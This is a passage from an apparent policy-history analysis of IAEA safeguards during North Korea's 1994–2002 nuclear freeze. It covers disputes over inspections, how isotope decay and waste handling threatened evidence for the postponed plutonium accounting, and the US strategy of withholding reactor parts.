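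Inspectors made short-notice visits to the area, but they could not be certain that the machines ran only at the permitted times each month. The IAEA wanted sensors that would show when the motors ran, and for how long, by detecting their vibrations and magnetic signals. In January 1996 North Korea agreed to a demonstration of the equipment. It later agreed to installation from October 1998, and by August 1999 the first part was in place, according to the IAEA.

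The gap thus lasted more than four years, although other measures reduced the danger. The mixer-settlers could not produce plutonium without spent fuel, and the known stock was in a pond across the river, under IAEA surveillance and, as canning progressed, under seal. Only fuel that the inspectors did not know about, such as an earlier core removed in 1989, could have reached the machines without disturbing the other safeguards.

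The IAEA also wanted to photograph the laboratory's second process line, which was nearly complete when construction stopped. Without a picture of its condition at the start, inspectors could not show later that nobody had continued the work. North Korea agreed to the photographs in January 1995, but the plant's operators objected. North Korea agreed again that September, but the operators raised new objections, and by December the inspectors still had no pictures. In January 1996 the two sides reconfirmed that baseline photography would continue at all the frozen plants. The IAEA's annual reports from 1997 to 2000 do not list the photographs among the measures North Korea was refusing, which suggests inspectors eventually took them. North Korea continued to refuse seals on some parts of the process, monitoring instruments on the waste tanks, and all sampling in the building.

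### Access to technical buildings

The sites of the 5 MW(e) reactor, the fuel plant and the laboratory also contained support buildings. When monitoring began in November 1994, North Korea said it had changed the use of some of these buildings, and the IAEA left those out of the freeze. The agency asked to visit them from time to time to confirm that their new use was unrelated to the frozen programme. Without visits, it could monitor only the buildings where it already had seals, cameras or inspections, and North Korea might move prohibited work into the excluded ones.

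According to the IAEA, the procedures agreed with North Korea provided for these visits. North Korea replied that it had agreed to freeze buildings directly related to its nuclear programme, but not those related only indirectly. It would consider individual requests but did not accept that inspectors had a right of entry. In May 1998 it granted access to support buildings connected with the oil-fired boiler, but at the technical talks the following month it was still refusing access to others. In August 1999 the IAEA was still asking for access to some buildings at the 5 MW(e) reactor.

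American officials told GAO that they had no evidence of unauthorised work in these buildings. They were more worried that North Korea could later cite the restrictions as a precedent for keeping inspectors out of important sites. The concern was reasonable because the accounting would require access to places that North Korea had refused to open in 1993.

### Inspections outside the freeze

The facilities outside the freeze came under a different arrangement, which in some respects let inspectors do more. Inspectors continued to visit some of these facilities during 1995, and ordinary inspections resumed in March 1996, after the supply agreement was signed. They visited most of the facilities a few times a year and went more often to the fuel rod store, the most important one. By the end of February 1998 they had also visited some of the roughly 30 locations around the country that held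 small quantities of nuclear material.

| Measure | Frozen plants | Facilities outside the freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Resident inspectors at Yongbyon; visits to Taechon a few times a year | Periodic inspections |
| Measuring nuclear material | Refused, apart from checks that the spent rods were irradiated uranium | Allowed |
| Reports on nuclear material | Still in dispute in June 1996 | Provided |
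| Swipe samples | Refused | Refused |

North Korea was thus most open about the least important material. Officials from the State Department and the US arms control agency still called the return of ordinary inspections a "significant symbolic move", because it began to bring North Korea back into the normal safeguards system. In 1999 the IAEA judged that these inspections took place "without major difficulties".

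Swipe samples pick up radioactive particles from surfaces, and those particles may be left over from work done years earlier. In February 1998 the IAEA asked to take samples in the hot cell of the old research reactor, a shielded room where operators handle highly radioactive material by remote control. North Korea refused, saying its safeguards agreement was not fully in force. Its refusals at the research reactor and at the laboratory suggest that it objected to investigation of its past activity, even where it accepted checks on current activity. That does not explain every refusal, since those over the support buildings and the sensors on the mixer-settlers mainly concerned current activity.

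### What the IAEA was confident of

The IAEA was confident that operations and construction had stopped at all five frozen plants, but it could not say whether North Korea had presented all the parts it had made for the unfinished reactors, or what it was using every support building for. Until the sensors were in place, the agency could not confirm that the mixer-settlers ran only when permitted, and it had no way of checking whether the liquid waste had been disturbed.

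American officials considered these problems tolerable. In November 1997 a senior State Department official told GAO that monitoring the freeze presented "no real problem" in the short term. Producing plutonium at the known plants would have taken fuel, labour and time, and the combination of seals, cameras and resident inspectors would probably have exposed any attempt to restart them. Despite the open questions, North Korea had no obvious way to produce a significant amount of plutonium at those plants unnoticed.

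Every year the IAEA also reported that it could not rule out that North Korea had diverted nuclear material. Its review of 1998, for instance, includes both this finding and an account of how it monitored the freeze. The IAEA could monitor the freeze and still be unable to rule out diversion, because that also depended on what North Korea had produced before the freeze.

The IAEA's confidence also applied only to places it could visit, and seals at Yongbyon could not reveal a plant elsewhere. In the late 1990s the United States suspected that North Korea was hiding a reactor or a reprocessing plant underground at Kumchang-ri, which was not on the list of frozen facilities. American teams visited the site in 1999 and 2000 and, according to Moon, found an empty tunnel complex.

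## The records and samples needed for the postponed accounting

To monitor the idle plants, the IAEA needed to know only their condition when the freeze began. The postponed accounting was harder because inspectors would have to reconstruct how the 5 MW(e) reactor and the Radiochemical Laboratory had operated between 1986, when the reactor started, and 1992, when inspections began. No inspector had observed either plant in those years, so the accounting would have to rely on physical traces and North Korea's own records.

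### What the inspectors had to reconstruct

The central question comes down to a subtraction:

$$P_{\text{removed}} = P_{\text{made}} - P_{\text{fuel}}$$

*P*made is all the plutonium the reactor produced before it shut down in 1994. *P*fuel is the plutonium still inside the 8,017 rods that North Korea unloaded that spring, and *P*removed is the plutonium that left the reactor in earlier fuel. *P*removed was little more than the declared 90 grams if North Korea's declaration was complete, but several kilograms if the operators had replaced much of the core in 1989. Albright thought in 1994 that North Korea might have separated 6 to 13 kilograms in all.

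Inspectors could find *P*fuel by measuring the rods. For *P*made they needed to know the reactor's power level over time, when it had stopped and which fuel was inside at each point. *P*removed is the difference between the two figures, so errors in either one affect it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspectors put *P*made at 35 ± 4 kilograms and *P*fuel at 25 ± 3. If the errors are independent, *P*removed is 10 ± 5 kilograms. That would strongly suggest that fuel was missing but leave open whether the missing fuel held enough plutonium for one weapon or two.

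The IAEA therefore also wanted evidence from reprocessing. Moon lists liquid waste as the evidence for how much fuel the laboratory had reprocessed, and swipe samples from its surfaces as the evidence for when it had done so.

| Evidence | What it would show | How it could be lost | Could the loss be repaired? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission products in the spent fuel | The reactor's operating history, including whether this was the original core | Radioactive decay; mixing rods from different parts of the core | Partly, by costly laboratory analysis |
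| Plutonium in the spent fuel | How much plutonium this fuel still held | Reprocessing the rods or swapping them | Not after reprocessing; otherwise inspectors could measure later, at greater cost |
| Liquid waste in the laboratory's tanks | How much fuel the laboratory had reprocessed | Pumping waste out, diluting it or adding more | No, though samples from 1992 would allow some comparison |
| Surfaces inside the laboratory | When it had separated plutonium | Cleaning; new reprocessing | No, apart from the results of 1992 |
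| Two suspected waste sites | Whether North Korea had hidden waste from undeclared reprocessing | Removing the waste or mixing in new waste | Partly, if contaminated soil or concrete remained |
| Pilot fuel plant | Whether North Korea had made enough early fuel for two cores | Dismantling the plant | Only through records of the uranium it had used |
| Operating records | How the plants had run, for comparison with the physical evidence | Destruction or forgery | Partly, by interviewing staff |

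Records of the uranium that passed through the pilot plant could have shown whether there was enough for two reactor cores. North Korea said that it had made the reactor's first core there and had since dismantled the plant. The larger fuel fabrication plant began producing metal fuel only in 1990, so a replacement core loaded in 1989 would probably have come from the pilot plant as well.

Inspectors wanted to see the suspected waste sites because the laboratory's tanks did not hold enough waste to account for large-scale reprocessing. If North Korea had reprocessed more fuel than it declared, it must have put the extra waste somewhere else. Albright (2000), in *Presentations by David Albright*, said that the waste in the laboratory was consistent with North Korea's declaration. He presumably meant its quantity, since the isotopes in the waste had not matched those in the product. IAEA staff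 compared that mismatch to finding one red glove and one yellow one, each missing its partner. The two sites had no seals or cameras, so nobody could tell whether North Korea had disturbed them after 1993.

Paper records could help connect this evidence, but North Korea could also alter them. GAO expected that inspectors would have to translate, analyse and authenticate the documents. The best way to test a logbook is to compare it with the fuel rods and the waste, so each loss of physical evidence also made the records harder to check.

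### The liquid waste tanks

In 1992 the IAEA sampled the laboratory's most radioactive waste. North Korean technicians were not equipped for the job and had to improvise, and officials told the agency that some of the technicians received excessive radiation doses. The samples showed the waste's composition only at the time they were taken. To find out whether anyone had changed it since, inspectors needed either new samples, which North Korea refused to allow, or continuous monitoring.

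Seals could not ensure that the waste in the tanks stayed unchanged, because inspectors can seal only the openings they can reach. They could not reach the complex system of pipes that connected the tanks to the rest of the plant. If the system worked, operators could pump waste out or mix something into it without breaking a seal. Cameras would not help either, because they can't show liquid moving inside a pipe. North Korea said the valves were closed, but the inspectors could not check.

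The IAEA asked to install electromanometers, instruments that measure the pressure of a liquid. In a typical arrangement, one tube releases air bubbles near the bottom of the tank and another does so at a known distance *d* above it. The pressure needed to push air out of each tube equals the pressure of the liquid at that depth. The two readings, *p*₁ at the lower tube and *p*₂ at the upper one, give the liquid's density *ρ* and its height *h* above the lower tube:

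$$\rho = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{g\,d} \qquad\qquad h = \frac{p_1}{\rho\,g}$$

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and both pressures are relative to the air at the top of the tank. Drawing off waste would lower the level, and topping the tank up with water to hide this would lower the density instead. For example, replacing a tenth of a liquid of density 1.3 kilograms per litre with water would lower its density to 1.27, or by about 2 percent.

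The method could not detect a substitute liquid of the same density, which would leave both readings unchanged. It also does not measure isotopes. The instruments would have helped protect the evidence but given inspectors little of the information it contained.

North Korea's view that the instruments belonged to the accounting had some merit, because the level in the tanks shows the amount of waste, which is a clue to how much fuel the laboratory had reprocessed. But the instruments were also relevant to the freeze, because pumping waste through the system would have breached it. GAO reported in 1998 that North Korea had turned down repeated requests to install the instruments.

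Adding waste to the suspected sites could harm the accounting as much as removing it. Moon wrote after the freeze ended that if North Korea moved liquid waste from new reprocessing there, it would change the sites' contents and greatly complicate any attempt to reconstruct the earlier history.

### The refusal to measure plutonium during canning

Workers had to handle each spent fuel rod to put it into a can, so the IAEA had planned to measure its plutonium then. At talks in September 1995, seven months before the canning began, North Korea accepted checks to confirm that the rods were irradiated fuel but refused any that would reveal the total amount of plutonium. It considered such measurements premature.

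Inspectors would have estimated the amount of plutonium from the rods' radiation. Each fission product emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, so an instrument that sorts the rays by energy can measure how much of each isotope a rod contains. Analysts use those amounts to calculate the burn-up, then use the burn-up to calculate the amount of plutonium. The basic gamma reading that North Korea allowed was too crude for this.

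In September 1995 Blix warned the IAEA's Board that measuring the rods after they were canned would be less accurate and could require opening the cans at significant extra cost. But US Department of Energy officials told GAO that inspectors could determine the amount of plutonium whenever North Korea permitted it. North Korea's refusal therefore postponed the measurement of *P*fuel and made it more expensive. It would become impossible only if North Korea reprocessed the rods or otherwise disposed of them.

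Evidence of the operating history was easier to lose, partly because interpreting it required knowing where each rod had been in the core. Rods near the centre usually receive more neutrons than rods at the edge, so a lightly irradiated rod might have spent eight years at the edge or a shorter time near the middle. This ambiguity had already contributed to a dispute in 1992, when the IAEA calculated that the reprocessed fuel had a higher burn-up than North Korea claimed, and North Korea replied that the agency had not allowed for variations between rods.

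Knowing where each rod had been in the core would have helped to resolve that argument, but North Korea destroyed most of that information when it unloaded the reactor in May 1994. It had offered to let inspectors pick samples from the pond instead, but the IAEA declined because it could not tell which part of the core those rods came from.

Some information may have survived in the baskets that held the rods in the pond. Wolfsthal, who worked on the canning for the Department of Energy, said in 2000 that the Americans and the IAEA tried to keep track of which basket each rod came from, and that North Korea kept trying to mix them up. His account, given from the American side, does not establish how much information the baskets still held. The IAEA was also looking at some rods that North Korea had discharged before 1994. These could show how far the irradiation had progressed by an earlier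 date, if inspectors could establish when each one came out.

Corrosion was another threat. Albright (1994) warned in *North Korea's Corroding Fuel* that holes in the rods' casing could release radioactive material. Caesium, one of the most useful fission products for measuring burn-up, dissolves easily in water. A rod that had leaked could therefore seem less irradiated than it was, and inspectors would underestimate its plutonium. According to Moon, about 700 of the rods were damaged.

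### What radioactive decay took away

GAO reported that the isotopes needed to reconstruct the rods' history were "dying out". It did not name them, but caesium-134 is a good example of the problem. The share of an isotope that remains after a time *t* is

$$\text{share left} = 2^{-t/T}$$

where *T* is its half-life, the time in which half of it decays. Physicists have measured the half-life of caesium-134 at about 2.06 years. Five years is about 2.43 of those half-lives, and 2 to the power of −2.43 is 0.19, so about 19 percent remains.

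The table applies the formula to fuel discharged in spring 1994 for three years: 1999, around when American officials had originally expected the accounting to start; 2002, when the freeze ended; and 2005, when KEDO later planned to deliver the first key nuclear components.

| Isotope | Half-life | Left in 1999 | Left in 2002 | Left in 2005 | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium-134 | 2.06 years | 19% | 7% | 2.5% | When, and how quickly, the reactor irradiated the fuel |
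| Caesium-137 | about 30 years | 89% | 83% | 78% | How much heat the fuel gave off in total, and so how much plutonium it made |
| Plutonium-239 | about 24,100 years | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | How much weapons material the fuel contains |

Caesium-137 comes almost directly from fission, so it builds up with the total heat produced, and most of it remains. Caesium-134 forms when a stable fission product absorbs another neutron, and it decays quickly even while the reactor is running. A rod that reached a given burn-up between 1986 and 1994 would have lost much of its early caesium-134, more than a rod that reached the same burn-up between 1989 and 1994. The ratio of the two isotopes can therefore help distinguish an original core from a replacement, the central question in the dispute.

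This calculation is still possible after decay, because anyone who knows the discharge date can work backwards from what remains, and the IAEA knew the date to within weeks. But the signal weakens, so an instrument would have to measure the same rod for 40 times as long in 2005 as in 1994 to record as many caesium-134 gamma rays. The far stronger radiation from caesium-137 would have weakened only slightly, and small errors would then have large effects on the ratio.

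Inspectors could instead cut up the rods and analyse samples in a laboratory. This destructive analysis can get more information from the long-lived isotopes. GAO describes it as far more complex and expensive, because workers would probably have to take the rods out of storage, ship them abroad and dismantle them, with radiation protection at every step.

In 2000 Wolfsthal said that the canned rods were no longer deteriorating and that little more of their history was being lost. GAO's warning two years earlier seems to contradict him, but both can be roughly right. The cans protected the rods from corrosion and mixing, though the caesium-134 kept decaying. By spring 2000 only about 13 percent of it was left, so most of the loss had already happened.

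Traces on the laboratory's surfaces were also becoming harder to interpret. In 1992 the IAEA had dated North Korea's reprocessing with americium-241, which forms as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the clock restarts with each separation. After *t* years the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

$$\frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}} = 2^{t/14.3} - 1$$

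In 1992, the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 would have been about three times as high in plutonium separated in 1989 as in plutonium separated in 1991. By 2003 it would have been only about 23 percent higher, so inspectors would have needed cleaner samples to tell the two apart.

### The dispute over preserving information

The IAEA tried to separate preserving the evidence from examining it. At the September 1995 talks it gave North Korea a technical paper listing the information needed to verify the country's initial report and the measures needed to preserve that information. North Korea took the paper to study. In January 1996 the two sides discussed it but did not agree, and the IAEA's team warned that without early agreement any chance of verifying the initial report "might be lost".

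North Korea answered at the next round, in June 1996. A report by Blix, which the UN Security Council circulated that November, summarises the answer. North Korean officials said that the agency's demands should not be excessive, and that any steps to preserve information should keep pace with the Agreed Framework. They said that verification itself was due when a significant portion of the reactor project was complete. They also said that the existing monitoring helped to preserve information, and that North Korea had provided a lot of information in the past.

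On 27 June North Korea presented its own paper on preserving information. Blix called it a step in the right direction because it adopted some of the IAEA's measures. But the paper did not propose how to carry them out, and it gave only limited information on the facilities that inspectors were already visiting. It did not cover "other" facilities, which North Korea said it would discuss when "the time comes".

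The "other" category included the nuclear waste sites and the dismantled pilot plant. The IAEA rejected splitting the information into two parts. It argued that evidence about these places was crucial to verifying the initial report and that North Korea urgently needed to preserve all of it. The IAEA's concern was justified, because North Korea was willing to discuss only the facilities that inspectors already visited, leaving the least protected evidence until last.

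The agreement's text still gave North Korea a reasonable case, because it postponed full compliance and did not mention preserving information. GAO accepted that North Korea's position on timing was consistent with the agreement. North Korea also told the IAEA that it would provide the information at the proper time, and so considered itself fully cooperative.

American officials familiar with the Geneva negotiations told GAO that North Korea also saw the delay as a way to make sure the United States kept its promises. If the country had settled the question of its past plutonium in 1996, it would have given up some leverage before KEDO broke ground for the reactors. An early accounting might also have revealed whether North Korea had enough plutonium for a bomb, and uncertainty about this may have had some deterrent value.

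The IAEA replied that its requirements applied to every state with the same type of safeguards agreement, and that a promise to provide information later did not guarantee that the information would still exist. The IAEA had the stronger argument about the evidence, though North Korea had the stronger one about the text. Inspectors lose little by waiting to examine a document that is kept safe, but they cannot make up for a delay in measuring caesium-134, because it decays.

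Some measures would have fitted both positions. Inspectors could have sealed logbooks without reading them, and measured the rods during canning but left the results under joint seal until the agreed date. North Korea would have had to trust that nobody looked at the results early, which would have been difficult given its accusations that the IAEA was partial. But this would have separated the duty to preserve evidence from the duty to disclose it, which the Agreed Framework did not do.

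Instead, the United States relied on persuasion. Its main argument was still that "full cooperation" implicitly covered preservation. In March 1997 the State Department instructed its delegates to the IAEA to also argue that, although the reactor parts were still years away, North Korea needed to prepare now if the verification was to go smoothly later. Department officials told GAO that they considered preservation a bigger problem than the gaps in monitoring the freeze.

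### The estimate of three to four years

The sixth round of talks, in Vienna in September 1996, made no progress on preserving information. The IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its member states, urged North Korea to take whatever steps the agency considered necessary. The talks continued about twice a year. In September 2000 the IAEA concluded that it would need three to four years to verify the initial report. From then on, according to the agency, the talks focused on starting that work rather than on preserving information.

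According to Moon, the IAEA based the estimate on its experience in South Africa. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the NPT in 1991. Inspectors then had to reconstruct more than 20 years of uranium enrichment, and they spent 21 months trying to match the plant's operating records with its declared output. The IAEA's General Conference accepted a positive finding in September 1993.

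South Africa's case shows that a late accounting can succeed even when the most sensitive objects no longer exist. South Africa had opened its facilities to inspectors "anywhere, any time, any place—within reason" and had operating records for them to work from. North Korea offered little access and few records, and the IAEA's estimate of three to four years was conditional on full cooperation.

*Verifying the Agreed Framework* (May and colleagues, April 2001) similarly concluded that inspectors could still verify North Korea's compliance with satisfactory accuracy if North Korea was open with them and the IAEA made a special effort. The IAEA's 1996 warning had therefore not come true in its strongest form. Delay had made verification less accurate and more expensive, but North Korea's lack of cooperation was a greater obstacle than the state of the evidence.

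In November 2000 the IAEA gave North Korea a work programme. Moon reports that it had three overlapping parts, dealing first with the facilities outside the freeze, then with the frozen plants, and last with the "other" facilities. This order partly met North Korea's preference, since it left the most disputed sites until the end.

North Korea would not discuss the programme, so in May 2001 the IAEA asked for just two initial steps, which were to examine some of the canned fuel rods and to inspect the Isotope Production Laboratory, a small facility next to the old research reactor. Both requests were relevant to the original dispute. Inspecting the laboratory, for example, could have tested North Korea's claim that leftovers from its 1975 experiment explained the mismatched waste.

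At the 17th round, in November 2001, North Korea declined to start either step promptly. The IAEA (2002) announced the following January that North Korea's main reason was the delay in carrying out the Agreed Framework. North Korea did agree to let inspectors see the Isotope Production Laboratory, on the understanding that this was a visit and not an inspection, and the visit took place in January 2002. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, called it a "small but welcome step". During 2002 the IAEA tried repeatedly but failed to arrange another round with the initial report on the agenda.

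## Withholding reactor parts to secure the accounting

When North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, it had been refusing the IAEA's special inspections for twenty months, and the agreement gave the agency no new way to force them. The United States relied on an incentive instead. KEDO would construct the buildings for the first light-water reactor, but it would withhold the key nuclear components needed to produce electricity until North Korea had complied fully with its safeguards agreement.

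Gallucci explained the reasoning in *Press Briefing by Ambassador Robert Gallucci* (1994), three days before he signed the deal. He valued the reactor project at roughly $4 billion and said North Korea could get the reactors and better relations with the outside world only if it resolved the nuclear issue. It would have to place any undeclared plutonium that inspectors found under safeguards and take apart any weapon it had made. When a reporter asked whether he really believed that would happen, Gallucci said he did not know whether North Korea had a weapon, and went back to listing what it stood to gain.

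The pressure would start late, after about half the money had been spent. According to the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Get $2 Billion in Aid Before Nuclear Inspections*, Gallucci told a Senate subcommittee that December that the builders would complete work worth nearly $2 billion before North Korea had to admit the inspectors.

### What American officials assumed

The case for this arrangement depended on four assumptions: that the freeze would hold during the wait, that North Korea would gain little by walking away, that it wanted the reactors enough to let inspectors examine its past nuclear activity, and that the evidence would still exist when they did.

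Gallucci defended the freeze at a House hearing about four months after the signing. He argued that North Korea had to perform first, so if the deal broke down before the promised reactors were complete, "we will still be ahead of the game" (House International Relations Committee, *North Korean Military and Nuclear Proliferation Threat*, 1995). His argument was sound for new plutonium. He said North Korea's two unfinished reactors could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, and he had told reporters in October that the country probably had not separated enough for more than one. The freeze on the five plants held until December 2002.

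But the freeze left the plants and the spent fuel in place, so if Washington withheld reactor parts, North Korea could threaten to restart a reactor. The chronology in *US-DPRK Agreed Framework*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit group, records North Korean threats to end the freeze or leave the agreement in 1995, 1996, 1997, 1998 and 2001.

Officials told GAO in 1998 that a North Korea that backed out early would have gained only "modest amounts of heavy fuel oil" and some help with storing its spent fuel. They said that if it later refused to account for its past nuclear activities, it would be left with the "empty shells" of two reactors. That was a fair assessment for the first few years, but on the agreed schedule North Korea would have received 3.65 million tons of oil by October 2002. KEDO also had to keep supplying oil until it finished the first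 reactor, so a standoff over the accounting would have prolonged the deliveries unless Washington stopped them and put the freeze at risk.

In their argument, the officials considered only what North Korea would lose. The shells would also have been a loss for South Korea and Japan, which were paying for most of the project. After spending $2 billion, the two countries would have had their own reasons to want the parts shipped, and might have pressed the IAEA to accept a less complete accounting than it wanted.

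It was harder to judge how much North Korea wanted the reactors. According to Gallucci (1995), *Prepared Testimony of Ambassador At-Large Robert L. Gallucci*, Washington could seek more than a return to inspections because North Korea was interested in them. Gary Milhollin, a law professor who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, doubted that North Korea wanted them for electricity. In *Messages Behind the US-North Korean Nuclear Accord* (Milhollin, 1995), he told senators that coal- or oil-fired plants would be faster and cheaper and would not make the country depend on foreign fuel suppliers. GAO reported in 1997 that North Korea would have to upgrade its power grid before it could use the reactors, and that nobody had a firm assurance that it would pay for this.

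An American intelligence report to President Clinton in March 1995 was even more pessimistic. According to NTI's summary, it concluded that North Korea would probably continue its weapons programme, and would let its plants be dismantled only if it had secretly developed another source of bomb material. If that was right, North Korea valued the reactors less than the officials' argument assumed.

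The claim that the evidence would last was the weakest. In October 1994 Gallucci said the two suspected waste sites "aren't going anywhere" and that inspectors could analyse them just as well in five years. He contrasted this with the unloading of the reactor that spring, which he accepted had done irrevocable damage. At the House hearing he said that the information from special inspections "will not perish". He was right in a narrow sense, because much of the radioactivity in reprocessing waste lasts for decades. But nobody was guarding the sites, and the accounting also depended on the fuel rods, whose short-lived isotopes were decaying. By December 1996 the State Department itself was expressing deep concern, in a cable, about whether North Korea would preserve the information.

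### The 1994 argument over postponement

Critics objected to the principle of waiting as well as to its risks. Milhollin (1994) testified at the same Senate hearing as Gallucci. In his testimony, *The US-North Korean Nuclear Accord*, he granted that the Clinton administration had no good options and blamed its predecessors for letting the problem grow. But he thought the deal let North Korea keep for at least five years any bombs it had already made, while the United States paid it not to make more.

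He worried mainly about the precedent. The United States had never arranged for a country to receive reactors while it was violating its inspection duties. Iran, which was in good standing with the inspectors, was already complaining that it was denied the same technology, and it might now demand the same exemption from special inspections. David Albright, whose plutonium estimates had shaped much of the public debate, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the deal was "not a good precedent if you want to strengthen safeguards", which governments had been trying to do since the Gulf War.

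Gallucci told the House hearing that North Korea's graphite reactors were legal under the NPT, and that the United States was trading ordinary energy projects for plants that looked like a weapons programme but that no treaty forbade. Iran had the intention, he said, but almost no capability, so there was nothing to trade for. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Three Points on the US-North Korean Nuclear Accord* replied that by this logic the only difference was that Iran could not blackmail Washington yet. The reply is strong because Gallucci's explanation of why the United States had to compensate North Korea also showed other governments that they could get something in return for giving up their facilities.

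A second complaint concerned the IAEA's authority. Hans Blix had said that a country joining the NPT had to accept the whole menu of inspection rights and could not order "a la carte". In Milhollin's view, Washington had let North Korea do that and left the agency "twisting in the wind". He contrasted North Korea with Argentina, Brazil and South Africa, which he said had to come clean before they entered the treaty or its equivalent. South Africa is a poor example for his case, because the IAEA reconstructed the country's past production after it joined the treaty. It differed from North Korea mainly in its openness. Gallucci had cited South Africa and Romania as states that revised their declarations and came back into compliance.

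American officials denied that the deal had weakened the IAEA. They told GAO that the deal committed the United States to seeing the agency's questions resolved. Gallucci reminded Congress that IAEA safeguards had exposed the false declaration. Both statements are true, but neither answers the complaint that a state had refused a lawful inspection and won a delay of several years.

Critics also said that North Korea had renegotiated its treaty duties, since other members could not put off answering questions about their past. One of the officials' replies was that North Korea would not move on this point in Geneva, so the choice was between a late accounting and none. Gallucci said that North Korea had always insisted it would never permit the inspections and now accepted them in principle: "We didn't lose anything in this agreement." Outsiders could not check how firm North Korea's position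 had been, because the evidence came from the American negotiators, but the country's conduct over the previous twenty months makes their account believable.

The other reply was that the freeze went well beyond what the NPT required, so North Korea had delayed one existing duty but taken on several new ones. This was probably a good exchange for American security, given how much plutonium the unfinished reactors could have made. It did not help the IAEA much, because the agency's problem was enforcing the duties that every member shared.

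Critics also worried that North Korea might exploit the vague dates. According to GAO, the principal American negotiator said that the United States had left out definite milestones because it did not want to commit itself to a schedule for the reactors. Even careful readers could misread the deadline for inspections. Przystup (1996), in *The Second Anniversary of the U.S.-North Korean Nuclear Accord*, described the inspections as a condition for starting up the reactors, although the text required them before the nuclear parts arrived. NTI reports that North Korea went further in 1996 and said it would give no information about the fuel rods until the new reactor was finished and running. That is hard to reconcile with its statement to the IAEA the same year, which used the agreed milestone.

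By March 1997, Victor Gilinsky, a former US nuclear regulator, and Henry Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, had argued in a newspaper article that the agreement as carried out had become "even less desirable" than the 1994 deal, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Assessing the Agreed Framework*.

### Why North Korea preferred to wait

North Korea had good reason to make disclosure its last concession, as a way to hold the United States to its promises. If the United States defaulted, North Korea could restart a frozen reactor, but it could not take back information that inspectors already had.

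The choice it faced can be written roughly as a condition:

$$q \times V > C$$

Here *V* is the value of two working reactors to North Korea, *q* is its own estimate of the chance that it would receive the parts after disclosing its nuclear past, and *C* is what it would lose in secrecy, deterrence and bargaining power by disclosing it. Nobody outside Pyongyang knew any of these values, but the condition shows why delay was so damaging to the American plan. Each year of delay in building the reactors lowered *V* and *q*, while *C* stayed much the same.

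The US government did not urgently need the accounting either. When North Korea was rejecting South Korean reactors in early 1995, Toby Roth, a Republican congressman, asked Gallucci whether that meant there was no agreement. Gallucci said it did not, and that the United States could carry on if North Korea turned down the only reactors on offer but kept its plants frozen. Doug Bereuter, the subcommittee's chairman, called this North Korea's loss, and Gallucci agreed. Both governments could therefore accept, for years, a frozen programme, regular oil shipments and an unanswered question about North Korea's past nuclear activity, but the IAEA could not.

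### Counting back from the first shipment

Given the IAEA's estimate of three to four years for the accounting, the latest date for starting without holding up the reactors follows by subtraction:

$$\text{latest start} = \text{date of first key parts} - \text{3 to 4 years}$$

Officials forecast the date of the first parts several times, and the answer moves with it.

| Forecast | First key parts due | Latest start for the accounting | Progress on the reactors by then |
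|---|---|---|---|
| Gallucci, October 1994 | About the end of 1999 | End of 1995 to end of 1996 | Supply agreement only just signed |
| IAEA officials quoted by GAO, 1998 | 2002 at the earliest | 1998 to 1999 | Ground broken, main building contract still to come |
| KEDO's delivery protocol, reported by the IAEA, April 2002 | Mid-2005 | Mid-2001 to mid-2002 | No concrete poured for the first reactor |

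In every row, the accounting had to begin long before the first reactor's buildings were complete, which was when North Korea's duty arose.

The original dates did not fit together. Shortly after the signing, American officials expected verification to start in about 1999, four years before the target date for the reactors. If it took the three to four years that the IAEA later estimated, it would have ended in 2002 or 2003, leaving KEDO a year at most to deliver the nuclear parts, install them and bring the reactor into operation. Nobody had that estimate in 1994, but the agency's work in South Africa, finished the year before, was a reasonable indication of how long such a reconstruction takes.

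The 2002 schedule had the same flaw. If North Korea had waited until the buildings were complete, just before mid-2005, and then cooperated fully, KEDO could not have shipped the parts until mid-2008 or mid-2009. The site would have stood idle for three to four years while North Korea continued to receive fuel oil.

### How each side's delay excused the other's

North Korea caused the first delay by objecting to South Korean reactors. The two governments had aimed to conclude a supply contract by April 1995, but KEDO did not sign one until that December. KEDO broke ground in August 1997 but did not expect to sign its main construction contract until 1998. GAO found in mid-1997 that KEDO had bought less than a fifth of the oil due by that October and could not pay for the rest.

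In March 1998, according to NTI, North Korea stopped inspectors from taking samples of nuclear waste, citing the late oil, the slow reactor project and the continuing American embargo. Washington had said it would not complete the reactors without full North Korean compliance. Each government was now making its own performance depend on the other's, and each could cite a real default by the other.

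Events outside the agreement added to the delay. North Korea fired a long-range missile on 31 August 1998, and Congress responded by cutting the money for oil. In January 1999 the dispute over the suspected underground site at Kumchang-ri held up the reactor project again. Full construction began in February 2000, and the IAEA reports that the project kept to its revised schedule from then on. But under that schedule, the first nuclear parts were due more than five years later than Gallucci had estimated.

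In May 2001 the IAEA asked North Korea to start the accounting with two modest steps. According to the last row of the table, the window for a timely start opened at about that time. North Korea was demanding compensation for the electricity it had lost because the reactors were late, and in June it warned that the agreement was close to collapse. In November it declined the IAEA's request, and its main reason was the delay in carrying out the Agreed Framework. The complaint was justified, since the reactors were years behind, but refusing to start the accounting was self-defeating for a country that wanted them, because it guaranteed that they would be even later.

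NTI reports that in early 2002 American officials argued that the inspections had to start soon to avoid interrupting the reactor project. North Korean officials were reluctant, partly because President Bush had just called their country part of an "axis of evil" and partly because they feared that the United States would not finish the reactors. The Americans were right about the schedule, but the Agreed Framework did not yet require the inspections.

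Bush's position on compliance was also ambiguous in the spring of 2002. He declined to certify to Congress that North Korea was keeping to the agreement, but he did not allege a breach, and he waived the requirement on national security grounds so that money for KEDO could continue. Clinton had done something similar in 2000, when he vouched for North Korea's compliance with the agreement but waived two related certifications, on whether it had diverted American aid to its military and whether it was seeking to produce bomb material. Bush's decision gave North Korea another reason to doubt that the reactor parts would ever come.

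KEDO gave North Korea the delivery protocol at the end of April 2002 and poured the first reactor's concrete on 7 August. By then the latest date for a timely start had passed.

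## How the freeze ended and what it had achieved

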